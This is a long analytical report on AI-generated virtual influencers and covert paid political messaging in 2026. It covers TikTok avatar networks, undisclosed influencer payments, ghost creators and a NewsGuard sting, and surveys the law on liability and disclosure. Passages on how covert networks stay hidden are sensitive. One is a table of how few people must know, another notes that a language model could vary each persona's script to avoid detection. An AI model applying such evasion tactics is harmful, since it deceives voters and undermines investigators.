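DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* describes at least 25 linked accounts that attacked President Maia Sandu and the governing party and called for protests on 25 March 2026. Most had the national coat of arms as their profile picture, and their AI-generated videos showed angry crowds, so they were not virtual influencers. Their reach depended partly on real local TikTok influencers with pro-Russian views, who repeated the calls to protest and had the largest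 followings and the most engagement of all the accounts involved.

The accounts had a combined 158,556 followers, and some of the protest videos had hundreds of thousands of views, but nobody came out to protest on 25 March. The videos may still have changed opinions, and the police had publicly warned that the campaign might be an attempt at destabilisation, which could have kept people at home. Even so, the lack of turnout is a reason not to treat views as a measure of influence. The campaign asked for a specific action on a specific day, a stricter test than any of the American personas faced.

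Fake AI videos and messages also spread in Japan around its lower house election. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* cites a survey by Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan, in which 51.5 percent of respondents believed such fake news. The figure concerns fake news in general, so it does not measure how many people would believe in an invented person or how many would vote differently.

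### Bait for money, and its side effects

Sam's own account and the sales pages behind Foster suggest that their political content was bait. Spammers on TikTok probably used politics the same way, if the company is right. Brud's case is more mixed, because McFedries professed ideals and the causes also suited the brands.

The same business can use real actors instead of artificial faces. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators" who reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, which AI helped write. The videos are cheap to make, and politics gets people to stop scrolling.

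An operator who wants money will usually tell followers what they already believe, because people pay for agreement. Such a persona is therefore unlikely to change many minds. It could still make supporters more confident, or move them to act, as the chatbots in the British petition experiments did. But the operators of Hart and Foster mostly asked followers for attention and money.

A commercial motive also does not make a post harmless. Whoever made the avatar that attacked Newsom may have wanted only views, yet the president passed the claim on to his own audience. Sam did not believe that all illegal immigrants should be deported, but his followers read the same words that someone who did might have posted. TikTok's finding, even if correct, covers only why the accounts existed, not how they affected viewers.

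### After the vote

The Democrats won the midterms on 3 November. Tech Times UK's *MAGA Influencers Face Uncertain Future After Trump's Republicans Suffer Midterm Election Rout* (2026) reported that human MAGA influencers faced tired audiences and questions about undisclosed payments.

The avatars may have affected the vote even though the Republicans lost. They could have narrowed the loss, or widened it, for example by making real supporters look fake. The avatars' effect is unknown because nobody compared voters who saw them with similar voters who did not.

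They were also a small part of the synthetic and disguised material in the campaign. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than 200 AI-made political ads by late October, with their electoral impact "yet to be seen". The day after the vote, Capoccia (2026), in *Falsi giornali locali e slopaganda*, reported that both parties' supporters had published AI videos attacking opponents and paid for partisan websites that pose as local newspapers. The nonprofit American Independent Media and an associated group spent about $400,000 promoting articles favourable to Democrats on Facebook and Instagram. The posts drew about 40 million views, roughly twelve times the highest estimate of the TikTok network's views at 37 videos per account.

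Any effect of the avatars would therefore be hard to detect in the results. A researcher would need to know which voters had seen them, and TikTok has been deleting the accounts.

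## How hidden backers shape the message

Reporters never identified the people behind Jessica Foster or the pro-Trump avatars on TikTok, so they could not find out whether anyone had paid for the posts. Human influencers are easier to investigate because they have names and contracts, some campaigns have to report paying them, and occasionally one talks about the arrangement. Their cases show how a backer's instructions reach followers, and therefore what a backer might gain by using a virtual influencer instead.

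### From campaign to post

A backer usually pays a consultancy or marketing agency, which writes a brief and finds creators, often through their talent agencies. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes new organisations that recruit influencers for parties, businesses and super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The article presents *Paid to Post*, a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, of how money, access and rules connect backers, intermediaries, creators, platforms and audiences. An earlier CDT report found that the intermediaries help campaigns reach particular groups and sometimes coordinate the messages, according to the CADE Project's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*.

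Schiffrin (2026) found in *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent* that New York City's government also hires influencers through marketing agencies to explain subjects such as voting and sanitation, and that these payments are not transparent.

The best-documented chain of payments starts with Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California in 2026. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, traces how $21,500 reached Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers. Steyer's campaign hired the digital strategy firm Group Project, which hired the Los Angeles company Gutsy Media, which paid Greene through UnderCurrent, the agency that represents him.

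The campaign's brief for influencers listed policies to highlight, including Steyer's plans for taxes and housing. It also gave sample content and described the audiences he wanted, such as women aged 18 to 54 and Black voters, according to the news site Semafor. Several creators said in emails that the campaign paid them to post three times a day but gave them broad freedom over what to say. In Goffman's terms, they still animated and largely authored their posts, while the campaign had become a principal that viewers could not see.

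On 15 May, the gossip account The Shade Room asked its 28 million Instagram followers whether they backed Steyer's plan to block a media merger. It added a note to the post six days later, after campaign filings had shown a $25,000 payment. Two creators who supported Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra had complained to the state regulator about posts that did not disclose payment, which prompted some influencers to add disclosures. The campaign said it had told influencers to disclose the payments and that doing so was their responsibility. The regulator investigated and closed the case without fines, according to Linzer and colleagues.

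Reporters could trace the chain to Greene because California makes campaigns report payments to subcontractors. Federal political committees do not have to name the creators they pay through an agency, as Weber (2026) explains in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*. Even direct payments can be hard to recognise. One congressional candidate's filing described $300 for Greene as "staff salary", although the candidate said Greene was not an employee.

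Some contracts also bar influencers from disclosing their relationship with the backer. Weber cites WIRED's 2025 report that Chorus, a Democratic-aligned group, offered influencers $8,000 a month under such terms.

Creators may not know who is backing them. In 2024, US prosecutors said that a Russian influence operation had duped right-wing influencers into working for it (Suderman and Swenson, 2024, *Right-wing social media influencers were duped*). The money reached them through an American company, Tenet Media. One of the influencers, Tim Pool, said that he and the others were "victims", the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

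### An offer with one condition

In October 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested how readily influencers would accept hidden payments. It invented a consultancy called R&H Strategies and emailed 60 US political influencers, offering each $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate. The offer matched each influencer's politics. Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) quotes the condition: "we ask that you not disclose that the video is paid content".

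Twenty-one influencers expressed interest without objecting to the condition, five declined and two asked about it. The other 32 presumably did not reply. NewsGuard then held 12 phone interviews with interested creators or their representatives, and nine confirmed that they would post without disclosing the payment. Three of the nine were talent managers speaking for creators, and one of those managers later denied accepting anything.

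NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports in its headline that 35 percent of the influencers "agree" to the deal, counting all 21 who were interested. The nine who explicitly confirmed are 15 percent of the 60 contacted, while the 21 are 75 percent of the 28 who replied. Any of these figures could overstate how many would have gone through with it, since NewsGuard commissioned no videos and paid nobody. Still, they show that a campaign with a list of 60 names could probably find several willing creators within weeks.

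The sting also showed that such offers can easily become public. Heather Overstreet, a conservative influencer from Missouri with 73,200 followers, asked the callers whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that", then posted a recording of the call on TikTok.

### Payments that outsiders can only infer

Without filings or a cooperative creator, investigators have to work from clues in the posts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that, over more than a year, more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, is an advocacy group critical of AI companies, so it had a motive to look for hidden pro-industry money.

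The investigation relied on links that usually sent a reader's browser through the address mycreator.studio before it reached the article. Many of these links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend is an influencer-marketing company, and under an archived version of its terms, creators earn a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer" through Urban Legend.

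The posts sent readers through a marketing company's tracking system, which few people would do without a reason, so this is fairly strong evidence that they belonged to paid campaigns. It does not prove that any particular influencer received money, and it is even weaker evidence of who supplied it. One post was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI, a nonprofit backed by figures in the technology industry. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* cites separate reporting by WIRED that influencers were being recruited for a campaign by the same group. Most of the other posts gave no sign of a sponsor, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

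Similar wording is weaker evidence of a hidden backer than a shared tracking address. In January 2026, many influencers attacked a bill on AI chip exports in such similar terms that they seemed to share a script, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. But people who agree on an issue also copy one another without being paid.

### Paid actors and invented bystanders

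Some human creators now do much of what a synthetic persona does. One woman in Missouri posted dozens of videos supporting Steyer in California. Weeks later, on another account, she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and supported a Senate candidate there. She then talked about Wisconsin on a third account. She had registered with SideShift, a company that matches creators with paid work. The New York Times found at least 87 SideShift creators who had posted for Steyer or for one of two Senate candidates, mostly without mentioning payment. SideShift said it advises creators to follow the disclosure rules.

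Ghost creators have even less say in what they post. They are performers who make videos entirely from someone else's brief, and some marketers have used them for years, according to Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?*. A casting advert in the anti-Democratic network that Tani uncovered offered $26 per video.

One of the network's actors, Frank George, played a news commentator called "William" and had also made adverts for massage cream and a meat thermometer. He told Tani that he got the job through a broker and did not know who was paying. The broker was Casgains, one of Caleb Chan's companies. Chan also co-founded the video company Virelox. George provided his face and voice for the videos, so in Goffman's terms he was only their animator.

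A real person reading an AI-written script does not trigger the label that YouTube automatically applies to AI-generated video, according to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, added that video models still had trouble producing a convincing speech to camera.

It is less clear who was behind the opinions. George called the videos "paid ads", but Chan said Virelox accepted no money from campaigns or other political groups. If that is true, the network made its money from advertising and attacked Democrats because those videos drew viewers. After the story appeared, Chan described the work as exposing "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026), so the motives may have been both commercial and political.

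Another network used invented people instead of actors. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 accounts that posed as ordinary users, including a nurse's aide, a data scientist and a pencil-sketch artist. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, generally siding with the chipmaker Nvidia. When the Financial Times published damaging allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dozens of the accounts defended him, six of them in nearly the same words.

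These accounts are not virtual influencers in the usual sense. Many of their posts were replies to politicians and policy experts, so they could reach readers who did not follow them or feel attached to them. The same network also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests an operator working for several clients. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had failed to identify their source. Nvidia's interests matched the messages, but that does not show that it paid for them.

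### When the messenger is synthetic

None of these investigations found a campaign secretly paying for a virtual influencer's posts. The closest thing to evidence is Zuhair Lakhani's remark that competitors of his company, Doublespeed, were accepting political contracts. A backer would still have several reasons to prefer a virtual influencer to a human one.

Human creators can refuse a backer's offer, as five did in NewsGuard's sting. Greene says he rejects offers every day and takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. Kendall Boyle, a Michigan TikToker with 21,000 followers, was put off by an offer to make videos about rising costs. The agency told her that the money came from Majority Forward, a group with links to a Democratic super PAC, but that her posts would not mention this. Majority Forward said that the email to Boyle had explained the federal rules and that the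 group had followed them.

This filter does not always work. Rob Flaherty, Kamala Harris's former digital chief, told Semafor that some creators had asked the 2024 campaign for thousands of dollars and threatened to endorse Trump if they were not paid.

The people who write and draw Miquela can refuse a brief, and a VTuber's performer can refuse to say a line. In a one-person operation, only the operator can object, and the student behind Emily Hart was willing to write captions he did not believe. He had no known backer, so his case shows only that one person can produce insincere political posts without anyone else's agreement.

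People involved in a paid campaign can also expose it. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) describes "Drew", who complained on TikTok about grocery prices near Dallas. In June, the man playing him posted a video admitting that "All of it was paid for" and that he didn't live in Texas. A progressive group had paid creators up to $30 per post for videos about affordability. According to Passionfruit's *Creators Paid In Smear Campaign Against Kamala Harris*, people involved in a covert campaign against Harris told reporters about it in 2024, although the organisers had kept their own backer secret.

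"Drew" also had a LinkedIn profile that contradicted his story. A generated persona has no former colleagues or old profiles, and nobody can phone it. Reporters can still check its life story against records, as they did with Jessica Foster, when the Army found no matching soldier. This shows that the persona is false, but it doesn't identify the backer.

A character's opinions can change suddenly. Greene criticised Steyer before supporting him, and had to explain the change when a reporter asked. Brud softened the views of the virtual influencer Bermuda, Miquela's Trump-supporting rival, though nobody is known to have paid for the change. Hosts on ghost-creator channels can switch sides too. A host called Felmon attacked Trump until May 2026, and a few weeks later the same man appeared on a pro-Trump channel attacking Democrats. Chan denied any connection with the second channel.

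One operator can also run several personas. Brud ran both Miquela and Bermuda, and the student behind Hart also tried a liberal character. Neither case involved a known political backer, but a backer who hired such an operator could have personas posing as a nurse, a soldier and a student deliver the same message to different followers.

### How many people have to know

How secret a payment stays depends partly on how many people know about it. The table gives the minimum number, counting one person for each organisation. The last column assumes that the same organisations arrange posts by 20 different influencers.

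| Version | Who must know that someone is paying | One face | Twenty faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human creators hired through one agency | backer, agency, each creator | 3 | 22 |
| A chain like Steyer's | campaign, three firms, each creator | 5 | 24 |
| Ghost creators working for a backer | backer, operator, each actor | 3 | 22 |
| Studio-made virtual influencers | backer, owner | 2 | 2 |
| Synthetic personas with one outside operator | backer, operator | 2 | 2 |
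| Synthetic personas that the backer runs | backer | 1 | 1 |

The real numbers would often be higher. A studio's writers would probably notice if a character suddenly took an interest in a Senate race. But an actor like George needs to know only that someone is paying, not who.

With human creators, the number rises with every face, while with synthetic personas it can stay the same. The sting allows a rough illustration of how much that matters. One of the 28 people who replied made the offer public. If everyone who knew of a payment had the same 1-in-28 chance of talking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 22 people would talk is:

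1 − (27/28)²² ≈ 0.55

For two people it is:

1 − (27/28)² ≈ 0.07

One leak is too little evidence to estimate the leak rate reliably. People who have taken the money also have more reason to stay quiet than someone who has only received an offer, so the actual chances of a leak are probably lower in both cases. A leak would still be more likely with 22 people than with two, because more people could reveal the secret.

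Even with fewer people involved, a campaign that paid the operator of a virtual influencer would have invoices and bank transfers, and perhaps a filing. But if the filing listed the payment only as "digital consulting", as some filings do for human creators, a reader would not know which social media accounts to look at.

### A following that can change hands

Campaigns already pay for access to audiences that someone else has built. Semafor describes many medium-sized and large accounts as small businesses that sell their followings to the highest bidder for political speech. Steyer's payments give an idea of the price:

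| Account | Followers | Payment | Per 1,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Eduardo Espina | over 14 million on TikTok | $400,000 | about $29 |
| Josh Greene | nearly 800,000 | $21,500 | about $27 |
| Foos Gone Wild | 3 million on Instagram | $50,000 | about $17 |
| The Shade Room | 28 million on Instagram | $25,000 | about $0.90 |

The payments covered different amounts of work, which explains some of the spread. At these rates, access to Jessica Foster's million followers would have been worth between about $900 and $29,000. The true value was probably near or below the bottom of that range, since many of the followers may have been bots or people who could not vote in the United States.

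These deals are temporary. When the campaign ends, Espina still has his account, and followers who dislike what he said can hold it against him. A virtual influencer's owner can sell the account, and the buyer gets the face, the voice, the back story and whatever attachment followers have formed. Followers would notice from the first video if a stranger took over Greene's account, but a stranger who took over Mia Zelu's could keep posting pictures that look the same.

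One sale of this kind has happened publicly, when Dapper Labs bought Brud and with it Miquela, and nobody has suggested that it had a political purpose. A secret sale to a political buyer remains only a possibility. The X account that reused Foster's pictures had been renamed many times, which shows how easily an account can take on a new identity, but not that this one had changed owners.

A buyer would have to be patient, since an abrupt turn to politics could drive away the character's followers. Campaigns work to a deadline, so renting Greene may suit them better than buying a persona and gradually making it political. Buying is more useful to a foreign government or an industry group that can wait several years.

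### Traces and reputations

Operators of synthetic networks also make mistakes. Riddance AI compared 622 transcripts from the ghost-creator channels and found more than 300 passages shared by two of them, according to TNW. The channels used the same ominous piano music, and one host's profile linked to another host's show. Shared faces and scripts also helped The New York Times find the 304 pro-Trump accounts on TikTok. A backer who runs 20 personas cheaply is therefore more likely to leave a detectable pattern than one who hires 20 people with their own ways of talking.

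Finding the pattern did not stop the network quickly. Riddance AI had been tracking the channels since June, and by September the channels had 45 million views. YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, but only after Tani's article appeared. A company that makes money from such channels can treat removals as a normal part of business. Chan wrote on X that he lost 95 percent of his channels in January, and by April he said he had 106 running.

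Several clues that led to Chan existed only because the network hired people. Reporters found the casting adverts and the actors' profiles on freelance sites, and George named the broker. A fully synthetic network would leave none of these. An operator could also have a language model write each persona a different script, which would remove the most obvious link between the accounts. Investigators would then depend more on log-in records, which only the platforms hold.

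Known studios such as Dapper Labs and The Clueless may be more careful because they depend on brands, and a secret political contract could cost them more than it paid. But reputation has not prevented undisclosed posts by human influencers, whose agencies also have names and clients to protect. UnderCurrent represents a lifestyle creator who received $25,000 from another candidate for governor, Katie Porter, and posted in her support. The creator deleted the post after the Times asked about it. UnderCurrent's chief executive said nobody had asked the agency to oversee disclosure.

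Some companies, including Doublespeed and Virelox, say they turn down political clients. No outsider has checked either claim, and Virelox published political videos anyway. A backer they refuse could go to another company or, if every established company refused, do the work in-house with the same ordinary tools that Hart's operator used.

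## Who answers for what a persona says

A persona has no legal personality, so it cannot own money, sign a contract or be sued. Any liability for its statements has to fall on a person or company behind it.

In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. When he asked for the money, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay C$812. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to a retailer such as Magalu, which owns its virtual influencer. It is much less useful when nobody knows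 who runs the account.

### Five parties and one false statement

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation over a lie published by a persona's account must prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them and was at fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, candidates for office must prove more than carelessness. They must show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

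The operator is the obvious defendant because they decided to publish the post. The student behind Emily Hart wrote the captions himself, so he could hardly have blamed anyone else for a false one. An operator who lets a language model draft an accusation and posts it unread has a better defence, because failing to check is careless but does not prove that the operator doubted the accusation.

An owner generally answers for what its employees publish as part of their jobs. If Dapper Labs' own staff posted a defamatory caption on Miquela's account, the company would therefore be liable. If it licensed the character to an independent studio, a plaintiff would probably need evidence that Dapper had directed or approved the studio's post.

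The backer's liability also depends on how much it controls the wording. A campaign that dictates an accusation word for word is responsible for it much as the operator is. It is harder to hold a campaign liable for a particular sentence if it pays for general support and leaves the wording to the creator, as several creators said Tom Steyer's campaign did. The control that attracts campaigns to virtual influencers therefore also exposes the campaigns to more liability, if someone can find the brief or emails that show it.

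Plaintiffs have had less success against model providers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A persona's followers usually see no such warning, but the words reach them from the operator, not the model provider. A provider is more exposed to liability when it publishes its model's output itself. In 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement about the campaign group Campact that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on X from its own account.

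Platforms have the strongest protection. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, an online service does not count as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied this even when a platform left a post up after receiving a complaint. The law also protects users, and the California Supreme Court held in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) that it covers a person who passes on someone else's defamatory text. It would probably cover President Trump's repost of the avatar that accused Gavin Newsom of corruption, though not any accusation Trump added.

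Section 230 protects a company from liability only for content that others created. It would be a weak defence for Meta's own AI characters, whose words came from Meta's model, though how far it covers text that a company's own AI generates is still contested. The Minnesota solar installer Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI search summary that falsely described the state's attorney general as suing the firm. Its case depends on treating the summary as Google's own words.

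### When the persona sells a product

Advertising law in the United States already covers endorsers who do not exist. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, defines an endorser in its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) as someone who is or merely appears to be an individual, group or institution. When some commenters on the draft asked the FTC to name virtual influencers, it replied that the wording was meant to cover them, as well as fake reviewers and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements".

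A persona's paid endorsement needs the same sponsor disclosure as a human creator's. The FTC wants online disclosures to be "unavoidable", so it does not accept one that appears only after the viewer clicks "more".

Under the Guides, a spokesperson who does not claim to speak from personal opinion or experience is not an endorser. Lu might count as such a spokesperson when announcing a sale at Magalu, since the character is the retailer's public face. Aitana López would be endorsing a cream by recommending it as part of a daily routine.

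An endorsement of that kind has a problem that a sponsorship label can't solve. The FTC expects endorsements to reflect the endorser's honest opinion and experience, and a persona has neither. In August 2026, a vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, said that a virtual persona "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits", according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). The remark followed a New York Times report on hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements. On this reasoning, "I slept better after a week" is false whenever a persona's account publishes it, even if the supplement works.

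The FTC can pursue advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries such as advertising agencies for such a claim, according to *The #AD Vantage Point*, a guide by the law firm Ward and Smith. An endorser is liable for a claim that they know or should know is deceptive, including a false claim to have used the product. Since a persona cannot know anything, the test has to apply to its operator, who knows that the character never took the supplement. "Should know" is also much easier to prove than the actual malice that a defamed candidate must show.

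The Guides are only advice on how the FTC interprets the law against deceptive practices. A separate, binding FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials from people who do not exist. Companies that knowingly break it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The invented British customers in the Guardian's report would be an obvious target if their posts were advertising aimed at Americans.

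New York has gone further by requiring identity disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's law on "synthetic performers" on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Anyone who makes an advert for goods or services they deal in must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in it. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the duty applies even if the advert is not otherwise misleading.

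The text of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), contains several limits:

- A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure intended to look like a human performer, but not like any identifiable one. Photorealistic personas fit this definition. A cartoon does not, and neither does a digital copy of a recognisable model.
- The advertiser must have "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic.
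- Audio adverts are exempt, and so are adverts for films, games and similar works that use the performer in the same way.
- The media that carry the advert are not liable, and the law leaves Section 230 as it was.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The first penalty is about 1.4 percent of Kapwing's estimate for one post by Miquela, but most of what an advertiser pays for one by Aitana López. The law does not expressly allow private lawsuits, so enforcement would probably fall to the state's attorney general, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*.

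Emily Hart's account shows the limits of commercial law. If the account had still been running in New York after June 2026, its posts selling T-shirts would probably have needed a label. Its captions about abortion and deportation advertised nothing for sale, so neither the New York law nor the FTC's rules would have applied to them.

### When the persona supports a candidate

Linzer and colleagues note that the FTC's guidance on disclosing partnerships does not cover political ones. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates campaign messages and requires many political adverts to state who paid for them. Whether an online post counts as such an advert depends on where the money goes.

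Under the FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024), a rule that took effect that March, an online message counts as a "public communication" if someone pays to place or promote it on another person's website, app or advertising platform. Promotion means paying the platform to increase the message's circulation or prominence. The definition therefore does not cover paying influencers to post on their own accounts, according to Covington's *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025).

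One of Miquela's posts would need a disclaimer if a campaign paid Instagram $500 to show it to more people, but not if the campaign paid Dapper Labs $74,000 to write and publish it. The campaign would still have to report paying Dapper Labs, but not in the post itself.

The FEC chose this outcome knowingly. It had asked whether to add promoted messages to its definition, and the six substantive comments split evenly. Supporters wanted voters to be able to recognise paid messages, while opponents worried about discouraging ordinary citizens from speaking. One opponent suggested covering only fees paid to a platform, and the final text does much the same. A Republican commissioner welcomed the result as "a win for free speech on the internet", according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023). Democratic commissioners Ellen Weintraub and Shana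 Broussard objected that influencers must disclose paid endorsements of toothpaste and should have to do the same for candidates.

Weber proposes closing the gap by copying the FTC's approach. Any "material connection" to a campaign, including gifts and special access, would require disclosure, as would paid attacks on an opponent. This would cover an operator who accepted free trips instead of cash. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a federal disclosure bill in July 2026, but it had not received a vote by August, according to *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (Austin, 2026).

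For now, the FEC could not enforce a better rule because it lacks the four commissioners it needs for a quorum. It lost its quorum when Allen Dickerson resigned on 30 April 2025, according to the *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) it filed in court. Without a quorum it cannot issue rules, hold hearings or enforce the law, though the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reported a backlog of at least 195 enforcement matters in early March 2026 and said that some current disputes might wait until 2029 or later. On 1 December, a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026).

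States have filled part of the gap. Austin reports that in August 2026 only California and Texas required creators to disclose payments from political campaigns, and that bills in Utah and Georgia had failed. California's rule dated from 2023, but the state's campaign regulator had to seek a court order to make an influencer comply, which could take months. On 19 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1130, which lets the regulator impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Stan (2026) reports in *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* that a wilful violation could also bring up to a year in prison.

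AB 1130 applies when a campaign committee pays a person to post about a candidate or ballot measure. If a committee hired the agency The Clueless to have a persona praise a candidate for governor, the agency would presumably be the person paid. The law would not apply to an operator who praised the same candidate to sell T-shirts, without being paid by a committee.

### Foreign money

Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections at any level. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks this law faces up to one year in prison for spending between $2,000 and $25,000 in a year, and up to five years for spending more. Based on the middle estimate of what the videos cost, a foreign operator who ran all 304 pro-Trump TikTok accounts could have spent either more or less than $25,000 in a year.

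But that calculation assumes the videos count as election spending, and many probably would not. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban but read it as covering messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat, not general comment on political issues. The line "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" does not call for a vote for anyone, and Trump was not on the ballot in 2026.

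Where the operator lives does not determine whether the work is legal either. An American committee may buy services from a foreign company at the normal price, as long as foreign nationals take no part in its decisions about election spending. Linzer and colleagues mention street interviews with Michigan voters that bot accounts based in India posted for a fee. Such work could be legal if an American group paid for it and made the decisions, and illegal if the money came from abroad. An investigator who traces an account to India still does not know who paid.

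Prosecutors have other laws to use when foreign money does reach American influencers. In the Tenet Media case, they charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with conspiring to launder money and to violate the law on registering foreign agents. Both defendants were outside the United States.

### AI in election messages

No federal law specifically regulates AI in political adverts, as Dale Leal notes. More than half the states have passed laws on the subject, and most target deceptive images, audio or video of real candidates. A persona posing as an ordinary voter is different because the speaker is invented and the candidate may not appear at all.

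Even laws on deepfakes of candidates have been hard to defend in court. In 2024 California passed one law banning certain deceptive AI content in the months around an election and another requiring large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and X and other companies challenged the rules for platforms. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform requirement conflicted with Section 230.

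American law protects false political speech more than false advertising. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to deny lies protection merely because they are false. Fraud and defamation remain punishable, but they require a victim and proof of harm or intent. The FEC can also act against people who fraudulently claim to speak for a candidate, and it confirmed in 2024 that this rule applies whatever technology they use. The rule would cover a persona presented as a candidate's press officer, but not one presented as a nurse who supports the candidate.

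Disclosed use of AI is easier to judge. Dale Leal describes an advert by the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, that showed his opponent James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis. The scene was invented, but it used remarks Talarico had really made. A notice about AI appeared 20 seconds in. Talarico knew the advert came from Paxton's campaign, so he knew whom to answer and whom to sue.

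### Europe, India and China

The European Union regulates who pays for political messages separately from the technology used to make them. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertising to carry a label naming the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The sponsor has to supply this information and the publisher has to display it. An operator who took money to publish a political message through a persona would probably count as the publisher. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising about that election.

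The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity. An unpaid operator could claim this exemption, though it would be odd to call an invented nurse's views personal opinions when the person who wrote them did not hold them.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, divides duties between model providers and operators. Providers must design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Rijo notes that this rule covers personas that chat with followers. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

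It is not entirely clear whether a persona's picture is a deepfake under the Act. The definition covers content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Mia Zelu's face may not resemble any real person's, but a picture of her at Wimbledon shows a real place and event. Evidently fictional or satirical works need only a discreet disclosure, and Rijo reports that the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 interpret this exception narrowly. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A persona's operator could review a caption by reading it, but would have trouble taking editorial responsibility while staying anonymous.

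Platforms have less protection from liability in Europe than in the United States. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and does not act quickly.

India and China put more weight on disclosing that the speaker is artificial. Since 2021, India's advertising self-regulator has said that virtual influencers must disclose that they are not real people. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden data marks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

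### A false accusation ten days before the vote

Imagine a photorealistic persona called Dana, presented as a nurse in Ohio, with 50,000 followers. Ten days before an election, Dana's account posts a video falsely accusing a candidate for Congress of hiding patient deaths at a clinic. The video does not tell anyone how to vote. The operator lives abroad and used a false name, and nobody knows whether the operator has a backer.

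The candidate's quickest option is to report the video. Section 230 lets the platform keep it up, but the account may break the platform's rules on impersonation or undisclosed AI. Instagram and TikTok removed the accounts of Jessica Foster and the pro-Trump avatars under rules like these, though only after journalists asked about the accounts. Removing Dana's account would not remove copies of the video on other accounts.

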